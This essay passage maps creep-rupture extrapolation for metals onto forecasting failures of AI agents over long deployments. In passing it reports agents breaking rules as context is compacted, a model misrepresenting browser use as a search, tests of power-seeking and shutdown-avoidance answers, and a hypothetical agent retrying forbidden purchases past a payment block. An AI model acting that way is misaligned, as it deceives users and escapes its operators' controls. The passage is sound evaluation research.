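Data from École des mines d'Albi-Carmaux allow a small check on real metal. The school lists 26 rupture tests on a polycrystalline nickel superalloy, including tests at 540 MPa at two temperatures. At that stress, one specimen lasted 68.6 hours at 705 °C and another lasted 2,848 hours at 650 °C. Starting from the hotter test, a C of 20 predicts 1,370 hours at 650 °C, about half the actual life. The school's fitted value of 23.4 predicts 2,190 hours, which is closer, but the school had already used these data in the fit. The fitted value is also an average over four stresses whose lines should, in theory, meet at one point but did not.

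### Errors in the formula and its rivals

In an early critique from the American aeronautics agency that later became NASA, *A Linear Time-Temperature Relation for Extrapolation of Creep and Stress-Rupture Data*, Manson and Haferd (1953) examined 40 materials, including steels, nickel and cobalt alloys, and aluminium. When they built master curves from tests shorter than 100 hours, the predicted long lives were often off by more than a factor of five, and in some cases by a factor of ten. The predictions were generally too long for 18-8 stainless steel and too short for another steel, DM, so no single correction would have fixed both.

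Errors in stress looked much smaller. For lives of medium length, the curve's estimate of the stress that would give a chosen life was rarely off by more than 10% to 20%. But life depends so steeply on stress that a small shift in the curve can mean a large error in predicted life.

Manson and Haferd traced the errors to two of the method's assumptions. At constant stress, a plot of log t against 1/T should be a straight line, but the data curved at very short and very long times. The lines for different stresses should also meet at log t = −20 if C is 20, but often did not. Earlier work had found values of C from 14 to 22 in different materials. In the worked case above, that range alone would spread the prediction from 7,600 to 36,600 hours.

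Their alternative was

(T − Ta) / (log t − log ta)

where T is in degrees Fahrenheit and Ta and log ta are constants that the engineer fits for each material. It has no basis in physical theory. Manson and Haferd chose it because plots of log t against T were fairly straight between 10 and 10,000 hours and tended to meet at a point. With data from below 300 hours it gave very good predictions up to 10,000 hours, where results that long existed. But they had designed the formula after studying such data, so this was not an independent test. They also warned that nobody could tell how far it would hold well beyond 10,000 hours.

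A stricter test followed in the 1960s. Mendelson, Roberts and Manson (1965), in *Optimization of Time-Temperature Parameters for Creep and Stress Rupture*, fitted formulas to NASA's own tests on three steels, then compared the predictions with results from a long German test programme on the same steels. They used a general formula:

(log t − log ta) / (T − Ta)^r

Setting r to 1 gives the Manson-Haferd relation, and setting it to −1 with Ta at absolute zero gives Larson-Miller. The predictions agreed well with the German results up to 100,000 hours, allowing for scatter and differences between the laboratories. For one of the steels, the NASA data behind the curve ended at 3,700 hours, so the curve was extrapolated by a factor of up to 27.

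However, the best value of r was 1 for one steel, 2.5 for another and −1 for the third, so the good agreement depended on fitting the form of the law to each metal separately.

*Metamodeling Time-Temperature Creep Parameters*, a much later comparison, tests twelve formulas on a high-chromium steel called P91, the nickel alloy Hastelloy X and two stainless steels. It similarly concludes that the best formula depends on the material and on the quality and quantity of the data. Engineers therefore have no universal master curve, even with a physical theory to work from.

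### How far engineers extend their data

The European Creep Collaborative Committee, in which laboratories and companies pool their creep data, usually limits extrapolation to three times the length of the longest test. A strength figure for 100,000 hours therefore needs tests of more than 33,000 hours, or nearly four years.

The Committee also asks for checks after the fit. The predicted curves must be physically plausible, so they must not show a hotter specimen outlasting a cooler one under the same stress. The fit must also reproduce the data it came from. The assessor then removes half of the longer tests and fits the formula again. If the predicted long-term strength changes by more than about 10%, that counts against the fit. In a similar check, the assessor removes the tests at the lowest stresses, which usually last longest and influence the extrapolation most.

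High-chromium steels for power stations show why such caution is necessary. In 1999 the Committee estimated that Grade 92, a steel with about 9% chromium, could bear 123 MPa for 100,000 hours at 600 °C. By 2005, with longer tests available, the estimate was 113 MPa. The fine internal structure that strengthens these steels coarsens slowly in service, and short tests end before it has coarsened much.

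If life varies with the tenth power of stress, which is an illustrative figure, an 8% drop in strength would cut the life of a pipe loaded to 123 MPa from 100,000 hours to about 43,000. The early tests were good measurements, but the metal had not yet undergone the weakening that would shorten its life.

### What could serve as a master curve for an AI agent

P is useful because it puts tests at different temperatures on one curve. The equivalent for an agent would be a measure of exposure where the same value means the same risk of failure, whether use was light or heavy.

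The number of compactions is one candidate for a measure that would do for rule-breaking what P does for creep. In Chen's tests, agents broke their rules more often as the harness repeatedly compacted the record. An evaluator could run some agents with one compaction per session, some with two and some with four, and plot rule violations against the total number of compactions. If the three sets of points fell on one curve, a dense run with 20 compactions could stand in for a much longer run with the same number. If agents in the denser runs broke their rules more often at the same count, something else would matter too, such as the amount of work between compactions.

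This would only convert one pace of use into another. To extrapolate beyond the longest test, the evaluator also needs to know the shape of the curve, and published results show several shapes.

The simplest extrapolation is geometric. If each step succeeds independently with probability r, a task of H steps succeeds with probability r^H. Mittal compared this curve with a straight line and a sudden threshold for 36 combinations of model and task. The geometric curve fitted best in 28 of them, and the other eight showed a sudden drop.

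In one task, Qwen2.5-72B had to follow a hidden chain by calling a tool. It succeeded every time at 2 and 4 steps, 87% of the time at 8 steps and 13% at 16. The geometric rule, which assumes a constant risk per step, predicts 76% at 16 steps from the 8-step result. Accuracy per step also fell during long runs, from 58% in the first third to 44% in the last. Part of that decline came from errors carrying forward, because agents seldom recovered from a mistake, but the assumption of constant risk is still wrong.

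*Beyond pass@1* (2026) also finds a faster-than-geometric decline in success rate. Under the geometric rule, Qwen3 30B's success rate on short tasks implies 33% on long ones, but the model achieved 22%. Across all ten models, however, the average success rate barely changed between long tasks (50.5%) and very long ones (52.1%), and Llama 3.3 70B did better on the very long tasks. Longer tasks may also be harder from the first step, so these figures don't isolate the effect of running longer.

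Other measures level off or fall after a peak. In the conversations that Dongre and colleagues studied, divergence from a reference model settled within about ten turns. *Voice-Based Conversational Agents as AI Care Assistants* (2026) covers 449 sessions with AI assistants for older adults' care. In sessions on physical wellness, the researchers labelled 3% of the assistant's turns as drift in the first tenth of the conversation and 38% at the peak, about two-thirds of the way through. Extrapolating from the opening would have predicted almost no drift, while extending the rise from the middle would have predicted too much at the end.

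### Forecasting rare behaviour from a small set of queries

The most developed method for forecasting AI failures extrapolates to more queries instead of longer runs. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to predict a model's worst behaviour over as many as 90,000 queries after testing it on 1,000 or fewer.

The method starts by measuring how close each query comes to causing a failure. A model's replies vary at random, so a request that it nearly always refuses may succeed once in 10,000 attempts. A query's elicitation probability, p, is the chance that it produces the harmful behaviour. This measure is useful even if the model never misbehaves during the test, much as engineers can learn from strain before a specimen breaks.

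The next step puts these probabilities on a scale where the highest ones should follow a straight line:

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

A higher ψ means a more dangerous query. Let S(ψ) be the share of queries that score above ψ. Jones and colleagues take the ten highest scores in the test and fit

ln S(ψ) = a × ψ + b

To forecast the worst of n queries, they set S to 1/n and solve for the score:

ψ(n) = −(ln n + b) / a

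They then convert this score back into a probability.

Suppose, as an invented example, that the line implies one query in 100 has an elicitation probability, p, of at least one in a million, and one query in 1,000 has at least one in 10,000. On this scale, each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies log10 p by the same factor, here two-thirds. Log10 p therefore goes from −6 to −4, then to −2.67 and −1.78, so the forecast probability for the worst of 100,000 queries is about 1.7%. A tester who tried 1,000 queries once each would almost certainly have seen no failure.

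Extreme value theory, the statistics of very large or very small observations, gives a mathematical reason to expect the straight line. For a wide range of distributions, the maximum of many independent draws tends towards one of three standard forms. One of them, the Gumbel form, has this kind of tail. Jones and colleagues argue that their scores should follow it, by analogy with the regular way language models improve with training, but the data only partly support this. The theory also requires the test queries and the later queries to come from the same distribution.

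For the main experiment, a model without the usual refusals wrote 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances. The researchers mostly measured the probability that a model would reply with one fixed harmful sentence, which they could calculate without sampling thousands of replies. They then used 100 to 1,000 test queries to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000 queries, for two Claude models and the base models behind them.

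Of the forecasts that extrapolated from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all settings, 72% were. The average error was about 1.7 orders of magnitude (a factor of 50), so the forecasts outside the factor of ten must have missed by more than three orders of magnitude on average. Many of the probabilities were so small that even these misses were small in absolute terms. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

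Jones and colleagues also tried less hostile conditions. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet with 100,000 different system prompts, such as instructions to act as a sales or medical assistant, and asked it multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown. Their forecast of the highest probability of a bad answer was off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the simpler method. Multiple-choice answers are weak evidence about what an agent with real tools would do.

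### Later tests of such forecasts

The method did worse on real users' prompts. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, used prompts labelled as toxic from the public WildChat collection and scored each by the probability that the model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested. In one case, which they chose to illustrate a large error, they extrapolated by a factor of only eight, from 250 prompts to 2,050, and the forecast was too low by 1.8 orders of magnitude.

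Extrapolation from a short test can fail for two reasons that will be familiar to a creep engineer. The tail of the scores may curve, so that a straight line through the highest test scores mispredicts the scores beyond them. Or the later queries may include a rare and more dangerous kind that the test lacked, in which case the line describes only the ordinary kind. No formula can predict the effect of a type of query that is absent from the data and unrelated to the rest.

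Schwarzer and Niekum therefore train the model itself to have a more predictable tail, which is like changing the alloy to suit the formula. In two artificial settings, this reduced the squared error of the forecast by factors of 14 and about 60. They warn that training could lower a model's measured scores without making it safer, for example if the model learns to leak a secret later in its reply, and they recommend checking the model with measurements not used in training.

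The original method was also limited because it relied on one fixed harmful sentence, while a model can give the same dangerous advice in many ways. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) estimate the probability of any harmful reply. They sample from a version of the model altered to misbehave more often, then weight each reply by how likely the unaltered model was to produce it. This took 10 to 20 times fewer samples than repeatedly sampling the unaltered model.

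They also found that an innocent change of wording can greatly change the probability of a harmful reply. For one request to the model Phi-4, the estimated probability rose from about 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in a thousand when another model rephrased the request. Estimates from 30% of 7,725 such rewordings gave a good prediction of the worst case among the other 70%. That is a short extrapolation. The description also suggests that individual rewordings were split between the two groups, and if so, nearly every request in the second group had similar wordings in the first.

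OpenAI has tried something closer to a public forecast. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took conversations with an existing model, removed the last reply and let the next model write a new one. An AI grader then counted instances of 20 kinds of misbehaviour. For GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed their predictions before looking at the rates in real use, although they had updated the method after the model's release.

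Across three releases, forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the actual rates. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4, of how often the model uses a web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had done a search, was too low by a factor of 21. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, and the actual rate was 35.2. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the simulation and the real service, so better simulation might remove them.

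Williams and colleagues also compared their forecasts with a simple assumption that each kind of misbehaviour would stay as common as it had been with the previous model. Their method was more accurate in 11 of 20 categories, but no better overall by the measure they had chosen in advance. Rates changed by at least half in 11 of the 20 categories, and their method was more accurate in eight of those. Publishing this comparison makes the result much more useful, because a forecast can look accurate just because little has changed.

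### More queries are not a longer run

All these methods predict what happens across many queries or across a change of model, but not what happens to one agent as it ages. Jones and colleagues suggest that their method could estimate how much longer a deployment can continue at low risk, but they measure that time in queries from the same distribution. An agent's history changes what it reads before each request, so its requests in session 60 come from a different distribution than those in session 1.

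If the company sends 1,000 misleading offers to new purchasing agents and uses the scores to forecast the worst score in 100,000 offers, the forecast may be very accurate for new agents, but it doesn't cover a copy of the agent that has accumulated 60 sessions of notes.

The word "accelerated" can hide this distinction. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) uses it for a test that repeats prompts under stress to expose rare failures sooner, and states that it does not assume wear-out. Pan and colleagues use accelerated tests to characterise how agents degrade and to verify that operators can detect, contain and recover from failures. These are good reasons to run a test, but none of them requires a formula that equates 15 dense sessions with 60 ordinary ones.

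Elicitation probability could still help with ageing, because the company can measure it in every copy without waiting for rare failures. The company could save a copy's memory at sessions 5, 10, 15 and 20, present the same misleading offer to each saved version, and measure the probability that the agent accepts it. If that probability rose from 0.001% to 0.1%, the company would learn that the agent was getting worse long before losing any money.

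If the company can read the probabilities the model assigns to each word, it may be able to calculate the chance of a particular forbidden order without sampling thousands of replies. This is harder for models that reason before they act, because the chance of the order then depends on the reasoning. The company would also need many copies of the model with different histories.

### A hold-out test for ageing

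An evaluator can check a forecast with a hold-out test, by fitting a formula to the early sessions, predicting the late ones, and only then comparing the predictions with the late data. Mendelson and colleagues did much the same with steel when they compared predictions from NASA's tests with the German results.

Early data alone can leave the answer wide open. Suppose the purchasing agents accept 0.33% of misleading offers at session 10 and 0.67% at session 20. Three formulas pass exactly through both points:

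| Assumed pattern | Predicted acceptance at session 60 |
|---|---|
| An S-shaped rise that levels off at 1% | 1.0% |
| A rise of equal size in every session | 2.0% |
| A doubling every ten sessions | 10.7% |

With 1,200 trials at each age, the two points would represent about 4 and 8 accepted offers. That difference could easily be due to chance, so the data would not even establish that the rate is rising.

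The company could organise the test as follows.

1. Run a group of copies to session 60 at the normal density of work, saving their states at sessions 5, 10, 15, 20, 40 and 60. Measure the chance of an unauthorised purchase at each age.
2. Give the analyst only the results up to session 20. The analyst chooses the formula by a rule set in advance and writes down a prediction for sessions 40 and 60, with a range.
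3. Add the simplest possible forecast, that the rate stays where it was at session 20.
4. Reveal the late results and calculate the ratio of the predicted rate to the observed one for both forecasts.
5. Publish every ratio, including the worst, along with the model, harness, memory system and kind of work.

The analyst should also refit the formula without half of the results from sessions 15 and 20, as a creep assessor would with the longer tests. If the prediction for session 60 then changes from 2% to 8%, the company should not use that prediction, however well the first fit matched the data.

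The company should hide late sessions from the analyst and, in a separate check, hide whole copies. *ContextEcho* (2026) measures changes of persona in long coding sessions, and checks one model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, on two sessions outside the main analysis. The change appeared again in both, with a size of 0.62 in one and 0.37 in the other, compared with 0.63 in the original session. This is useful evidence that the effect is not peculiar to one session, but it does not test whether the first half of a session predicts the second, which the company needs to know to set a limit on running time.

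One successful test would not justify much confidence, because an agent can change abruptly. The safety of Shao and colleagues' customer-service agent held steady for 50 rounds and then collapsed. A formula fitted to those 50 rounds would have predicted no change, and hold-out tests within them would have supported that prediction.

### How far to extrapolate without a law

Drift in AI agents has no known law comparable to thermal activation. Physicists understand how heat speeds up the movement of atoms in a metal, so an engineer has reason to expect a particular relation between creep at 1,000 °C and creep at 900 °C. Nothing similar relates drift in one session packed with four sessions' work to drift over four separate sessions, or drift with a full context to drift with a long-lived memory. An evaluator can fit a curve in either case, but has no independent reason to believe that it holds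 beyond the test data.

The Committee's limit on extrapolation, three times the duration of the longest test, should not become a rule for AI, because AI evaluators lack the evidence behind it. The limit depends on decades of long creep tests, on alloys whose composition stays the same for years, and on a theory of why the extrapolation should work. Even with that support, engineers overestimated the strength of Grade 92.

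When failure could cause serious harm, a more defensible starting point is not to extrapolate at all. The company would base its limit on runs that reached the full exposure at the normal density of work. If it wants copies to work for 60 sessions between resets, it should test copies for 60 sessions. If hold-out tests succeed over several versions of the agent, and the company publishes the errors, that record could later justify a modest extension for failures that are cheap and easy to reverse, such as a duplicate order for paper.

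This restriction limits the company less than it would limit an engine maker, because a simulator can run 60 sessions far faster than a laboratory can run a 100,000-hour creep test. If the company later wants to allow 120 sessions, it can usually run some copies for that long and see how they behave. It needs a formula mainly for failures too rare to appear in those runs.

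## Turn an estimated life into a permitted running time

An extrapolation from creep tests gives the life of a typical specimen, and about half of all specimens break sooner. The engineer must therefore choose a shorter time that nearly every blade will survive. The margin depends on how much specimens differ and on what damage a broken blade would do. The company with the purchasing agents, by contrast, hopes to see no unauthorised purchases in its tests, but it can still calculate how high the risk might be if it sees none.

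### From a typical life to a minimum life

Two bars of the same alloy, tested at the same stress and temperature, can break at quite different times. In *Creep-Rupture Reliability Analysis*, Peralta-Duran and Wirsching (1984) described this scatter as variation in creep strength, the stress a specimen can bear for a given time. In the alloys they studied, the standard deviation was usually below 10% of the typical strength, similar to the scatter in ordinary strength at room temperature.

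Life varies far more than strength because it depends steeply on stress. If strength has a standard deviation of 8% and life falls with the eighth power of stress, the weakest 1% of specimens are at least 17% weaker than the typical one. Under the same load, they last at most 0.83^8, or about 23%, as long. A typical life of 24,700 hours at 900 °C becomes a minimum life of about 5,600 hours.

Engineers draw a minimum-property curve through such low values and read lives from it instead of from the master curve. They also have to allow for the small number of specimens, since a few dozen tests give only a rough estimate of the strength of the weakest 1%. *DUCTILE* (2026), which describes an AI agent for engineering analysis, explains that an allowable value in aerospace is one that a stated percentage of the material exceeds, at a stated level of confidence. The strict level, called A-basis,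 requires 99% of the material to exceed the value, with 95% confidence.

Extrapolating from short tests adds its own error. Peralta-Duran and Wirsching fitted the Larson-Miller formula to ten sets of short tests, mostly under 1,000 hours, and compared its predictions with results from tests that mostly lasted 12 to 18 months. The formula overestimated the average long-term strength in eight of the ten sets. For the alloy Incoloy 625, the real strength was 48% of the prediction.

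They combined these uncertainties in a safety index:

β = ln(median strength / median stress) / √(ln[(1 + C_R²) × (1 + C_S²)])

C_R and C_S are the standard deviations of strength and stress, each as a fraction of its mean. If strength and stress are both lognormal, the chance of failure is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below −β. A one-in-10,000 chance of failure requires a β of 3.72.

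In their example, a part made of Hastelloy X had to carry a load for 40 years at 593 °C. The Larson-Miller formula predicted a typical strength of 176 MPa. After allowing for past prediction errors and a load that varied by 25%, they could permit a typical stress of only 54 MPa. The Manson-Haferd formula gave 45 MPa, so the part would need 20% more metal, and they could not explain the disagreement. Temperature mattered even more. For a slightly thicker part, a 5% uncertainty in temperature raised the calculated risk from 3.4 in a million to 440 in a million. They call such figures "notional" because a calculation with this many assumptions cannot predict how often real parts will break.

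### The life-fraction rule

A blade does not spend its whole life at one temperature and stress. Engineers handle this with the life-fraction rule, also called Robinson's rule. They divide the time spent in each condition by the rupture life in that condition and add the results:

D = t₁/t_r1 + t₂/t_r2 + …

The rule predicts failure when D reaches 1. Take the alloy from the earlier example, with typical lives of 24,700 hours at 900 °C and 12,200 hours at 915 °C. A blade that has run for 6,000 hours at 900 °C and 3,000 hours at 915 °C has used

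6,000/24,700 + 3,000/12,200 = 0.243 + 0.246 = 0.489

or about 49% of its life. The 3,000 hotter hours cost as much life as the 6,000 cooler ones.

With the scatter assumed above, about 13% of blades would already have broken by this nominal halfway point. If the engineer uses minimum lives instead, the same service adds up to more than 200%, so the blades should have come out much earlier.

Researchers at the German Aerospace Center, Lufthansa Technik and a German university apply the rule flight by flight in *A small-scale creep test for calibrating an efficient lifetime model* (Dresbach, Wischek and colleagues, 2022). They first simulated the temperature and stress throughout a high-pressure turbine blade under 48 engine conditions. For each recorded flight, a program interpolates between these results, uses the Larson-Miller parameter to find the rupture life at each point in the blade,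 and adds the fraction of that life that the flight consumed. The calculation takes about three hours for a blade with 2,700 take-offs.

The researchers checked the lives in the formula by testing tiny specimens cut from the internal walls of used single-crystal blades. They chose loads intended to break the specimens after 1, 10 or 100 hours, and found the metal slightly stronger than the original model had predicted.

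Lufthansa Technik calibrates the resulting sum against actual scrap rates rather than treating it as a direct forecast of breakage. The program calculates damage for one representative blade, but the blades in a real set wear differently and engineers seldom scrap all of them. The company therefore starts with an airline whose scrap rates it knows well, relates the share of blades scrapped to the calculated damage, and uses that relationship to estimate scrap rates for other airlines. An operator of AI agents who wanted to use the rule would need a similar record of calculated damage and actual failures.

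One of the rule's several known weaknesses is that any error in the rupture lives passes directly into the sum. In *Creep-life prediction of service-exposed turbine blades*, Marahleh, Kheder and Hamad (2006) tested specimens cut from nickel-alloy blades that had been in service. Their Larson-Miller predictions were too short for service lives above 80,000 hours. They attribute this to changes in the metal's internal structure during long operation. That error would lead engineers to retire blades early, but the error went the other way in most of Peralta-Duran and Wirsching's data sets, so engineers cannot assume that the formula errs on the safe side.

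The rule also doesn't account for the order of operating conditions. A short spell at 1,100 °C can cause rafting, after which the metal creeps differently at lower temperatures, but the sum is the same whether that spell comes at the beginning of the blade's life or at the end. The sum leaves out damage from chemical attack or repeated heating and cooling unless the engineer adds separate terms.

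### How consequences set the margin

A broken blade is expensive, but a turbine disc that bursts can throw heavy fragments through the aircraft. US rules treat the two cases differently. Engine makers must plan to withdraw each life-limited part at an approved life, before it can have hazardous effects (Federal Aviation Administration [FAA], 2022). Life-limited parts are rotating and major static parts whose failure is likely to endanger the aircraft, such as discs, hubs, shafts and high-pressure casings. Individual blades are not on the FAA's list, although the list is not exhaustive.

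The approved life is a minimum rather than an average. For a rotating part, FAA guidance sets it at the smallest number of flights that would start a crack about 0.8 mm long and 0.4 mm deep. The part must come out of service at that limit, even if nobody has found a crack in it.

For blades, the rules require the engine to survive a failure. The maker must run an engine at its maximum permitted speed, release the most critical compressor or fan blade, and show that the engine contains the damage for at least 15 seconds without catching fire or breaking its mountings. The text on RisingUp, an aviation website, requires the same for the most critical turbine blade. The maker chooses that blade by considering its weight and the strength of the hot casing around it. Analysis can replace one of the two tests under certain conditions.

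In a "contained" failure, no fragment passes through the engine's structure, but FAA guidance allows fragments to leave through the intake or exhaust. High-pressure casings have themselves burst from fatigue and caused fires. When the FAA adopted the rule on life-limited parts, it noted that engine makers had already begun to set fixed lives for some static parts.

An AI agent needs something to contain its failures too. Bouke (2026), in *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents*, splits the chance of a harmful step into two factors:

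chance of an effect outside the agent's limits = chance that the agent attempts it × chance that its surroundings let it through

Training and instructions mainly reduce the number of attempts, while permissions and isolation mainly reduce the share that succeed. In 20 of the 22 incidents Bouke examined, the system's environment did not block the effect. That proportion probably overstates how often controls fail, because blocked attempts are less likely to become published incidents.

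For the purchasing agent, the payment system could serve as the casing. If it blocks 90% of forbidden orders, it cuts completed unauthorised purchases by a factor of ten only if the agent gives up after being blocked. If the agent tries five times, and each attempt has an independent 10% chance of being missed, the chance that at least one order gets through is 41%. The payment system should therefore suspend a copy of the agent after its first blocked order.

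The company can also copy the blade test by instructing an agent to place the most damaging orders its permissions allow, connecting it to a simulated payment system at the busiest time of the month, and counting how many orders get through. It should repeat the test later, since staff may have added exceptions to the spending rules. A payment system can't contain every failure, such as the agent emailing a confidential contract to an outsider.

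Good containment lets the company accept a higher chance of failure and hence a longer running time. Suppose it accepts a 1% chance that a copy makes an unauthorised purchase before its next reset, and has estimated that 3% of copies fail by session 60. From the Weibull curve, the permitted time is

t = 60 × (ln(1/0.99) / ln(1/0.97))^(1/k)

which gives 6 full sessions if k is 0.5, 19 if k is 1 and 34 if k is 2. Wear-out permits the longest run here because it leaves fewer failures for the early sessions. Bouke derives a similar limit for agents with a constant hazard that can also finish or stop safely, and warns that an agent may behave differently if it knows how many attempts remain. Changing the limit could then change the hazard from which the company calculated it.

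### Bounding the risk after tests without failures

Now suppose the company has seen no failures at all. It has run 300 copies for the full 60 sessions each, under realistic conditions, and none made an unauthorised purchase. The true chance of failure could still be above zero. If it is p for each run, and the runs are independent, the chance that all 300 succeed is

(1 − p)^300

The company finds the value of p at which such a clean result would occur only 5% of the time:

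p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) = 0.99%

This is the upper bound at 95% confidence. If the true rate were higher, fewer than one test campaign in 20 would produce a clean result. The rule of three approximates the bound as about 3 divided by the number of runs. *ANI-Gamut* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate computer networks, uses this rule to plan a few hundred runs for each setting where the goal is to show a damage rate below 1%. The exact minimum for a 1% bound is 299 runs, which Kaur (2026) also calculates in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*.

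Shorter runs are much weaker evidence. If the 300 clean runs lasted only 10 sessions each, they show that survival to session 10 is at least 0.05^(1/300), or 99.0%. To reach session 60, the company has to assume a value of k. Under the Weibull curve,

S(60) = S(10)^(6^k)

If the hazard is constant, k is 1 and the probability of surviving to session 60 is at least 0.990^6, or 94.2%, so the probability of failure is at most about 6%. If k is 2, the probability of survival could be as low as 0.990^36, or 69.8%, which raises the bound on failure to about 30%.

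| k | Bound on failure by session 60 after 300 clean runs of 10 sessions | Clean 10-session runs needed for a 1% bound | Total sessions in those runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.4% | 731 | 7,310 |
| 1 | 5.8% | 1,789 | 17,890 |
| 2 | 30% | 10,731 | 107,310 |

Full-length runs need 299 copies and 17,940 sessions, whatever the value of k. When the hazard is constant, short runs need almost the same total, because only the total number of sessions matters. When k is 2, short runs need six times as many sessions. Since nobody knows k for these agents, the company should run each copy for the full 60 sessions.

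Some proposed tests are much smaller. *DUCTILE* recommends at least ten consecutive passes on each task before deployment. At 95% confidence, ten passes show only that the agent succeeds on that task at least 74% of the time. *DUCTILE* also expects hundreds of different tasks, which together provide far more evidence, but the evidence for any one critical task remains limited.

The mix of work matters for the same reason. Suppose only 30 of the company's 300 runs resembled work in departments that press the agent to bend the rules. For those departments, the clean record gives a bound of 9.5%, not 1%. To account for such differences, *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) estimates the failure rate for each kind of demand and weights it by how common that demand is in service. If a third of the company's copies work in demanding departments, a test in which only a tenth of the runs resemble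 that work will not represent the fleet.

### What a 1% bound means for 200 copies

A risk of 1% sounds small for one agent, but the company has 200 of them. At the upper bound, it would expect about two copies to fail in every 60-session cycle. If the copies fail independently, the chance that at least one fails is

1 − (1 − 0.0099)^200 = 86%

Bouke points out that separate agents may not be independent, since they can share a model or an environment. If independence can't be assumed, a 1% risk per copy could mean anything from a 1% chance to near-certainty that at least one copy fails. Copies that share a fault could also fail together.

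These figures describe the worst rate that the test has not ruled out at 95% confidence. The likely rate may be much lower. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, give a formula for an observer who starts with no useful knowledge of the failure rate. If a system with a constant hazard has worked for a time t₀ without failure, the chance that it works for a further time t is

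t₀ / (t₀ + t)

The system therefore has an even chance of running without failure for as long as it already has. The company's 300 runs amount to 18,000 clean sessions, and the fleet's next cycle contains 12,000 sessions. The formula gives a 40% chance of at least one failure in that cycle.

Whether that is acceptable depends on how much a forbidden purchase could cost. If the payment system limits each copy to $500 before a person approves more, two failures cost at most about $1,000, and the company might reasonably allow 60 sessions. If one forbidden payment could bankrupt the company, a 1% bound is far too weak. To show with 95% confidence that the chance of any failure in a cycle is below 5%, the company would need about 11,700 clean full-length runs, or about 700,000 sessions, even if the copies fail independently.

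Risk also accumulates over repeated cycles. *A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) shows mathematically that if some minimum chance of breaking a safety rule remains at every opportunity, an eventual violation becomes almost certain. The relevant exposure is the number of these opportunities, which may be much smaller than the number of messages.

### Limits of statistical demonstration

Software engineers faced this problem long before AI agents. Civil aircraft makers had to show that some critical systems would fail catastrophically less than once in a billion hours. Even at that rate, Littlewood and Strigini calculate, 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have roughly a 10% chance of one such failure. But someone with no prior knowledge would need to see a billion failure-free hours to believe that the median life was a billion hours.

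Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, reached the same conclusion from a different calculation. For a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, testing 10,000 copies at once would take an expected 114 years to produce one failure. They assumed a constant failure rate, which doesn't hold for an agent with persistent memory. If the rate changes with time, they note, the tester has to put the system into a state typical of each point in its mission and measure the rate there, which takes even more testing.

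Success with earlier products gives only limited assurance about the next one. Littlewood and Strigini consider a development method that has succeeded on all n previous products. An observer who knew nothing else would give the next product an (n + 1)/(n + 2) chance of success. If ten earlier versions of the purchasing agent met their target, the eleventh would have an 11 in 12 chance of doing so. This estimate assumes that the new version resembles the old ones, and nobody has a good measure of similarity.

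Engineers cannot simply add a safety margin to software as they would to a blade. A stronger blade can usually bear a slightly larger load, but software may fail on one combination of inputs and work on another that looks more demanding. Software often has no measurable stress that a designer could keep 20% below a limit.

Butler and Finelli describe one encouraging exception. Testing takes far less calendar time if a system receives few inputs in service and engineers can test it much faster than real time. In their example, cutting the inputs from ten a second to one a month reduces the expected test time from over a million years to 16 days. They set this case aside because aircraft controls do not work that way, but a purchasing agent might. If a simulated session takes ten minutes, 100 parallel copies could complete the company's 18,000 sessions in about 30 hours.

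Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *"Validation of ultra-high dependability…" – 20 years on*, accept that faster computers have made much larger tests possible. They still defend their main conclusion, because the doubt is then whether the simulator is realistic and the program that judges the results is correct. For example, if the company's checker detects only 80% of unauthorised purchases, the 1% bound becomes about 1.25%. If it misses an entire type of purchase, the clean result gives no bound for that type. Littlewood and Strigini also deny having set a universal numerical limit, since the achievable claim depends on the system, the evidence and the budget.

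Kaur makes a similar reply about AI safety tests. A clean result can be strong evidence about fairly common failures but is weak evidence about rare ones. Kaur compares the hypothesis that the failure rate is p with the hypothesis that it is half of p. With 520 clean trials, the odds in favour of the lower rate rise about 14-fold if p is 1%, but only by about 30% if p is 0.1%. Even 100,000 clean trials cannot double the odds if p is below 1.4 in 100,000.

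A test that better separates safe systems from unsafe ones can help more than a longer test. If an attack succeeded against 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of safe ones, one failed attack would provide about as much evidence as 4,400 clean trials at a 0.1% failure rate. These success rates are invented, and finding such a test for slow changes in an agent would be a research problem. But if the company can find requests that old, degraded copies accept and healthy ones refuse, it should use them.

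The most relevant recent work asks what happens when an agent tries repeatedly. Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, consider a dangerous task with several steps. An evaluator tests each step separately and sees no successes. What this proves about a long series of attempts depends on whether the agent loses its progress when it fails. If each of k steps has a small chance p of success, the chance of completing the task within B attempts is approximately

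B × p^k, if every failure sends the agent back to the start

(B × p)^k / k!, if the agent keeps all its progress

With four steps, a 0.1% chance of success at each and 100 attempts, an agent that keeps its progress between attempts has about a four in a million chance of succeeding, compared with about one in 10 billion for an agent that loses it. Keeping progress makes success roughly 40,000 times as likely.

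The researchers applied their exact method to a published test of two Gemini 1.0 models, in which each model had failed all ten attempts at each of four steps. These results imply, at 97.5% confidence, that the chance of completing the task stays below 1% for up to 169 attempts if every failure erases the agent's progress, but for only 10 if the agent keeps all its progress. A computer-assisted proof raises the 169 to 185. An agent that keeps notes on half-finished work is closer to the second case, so persistent memory can shorten the permitted running time even if the agent does not degrade.

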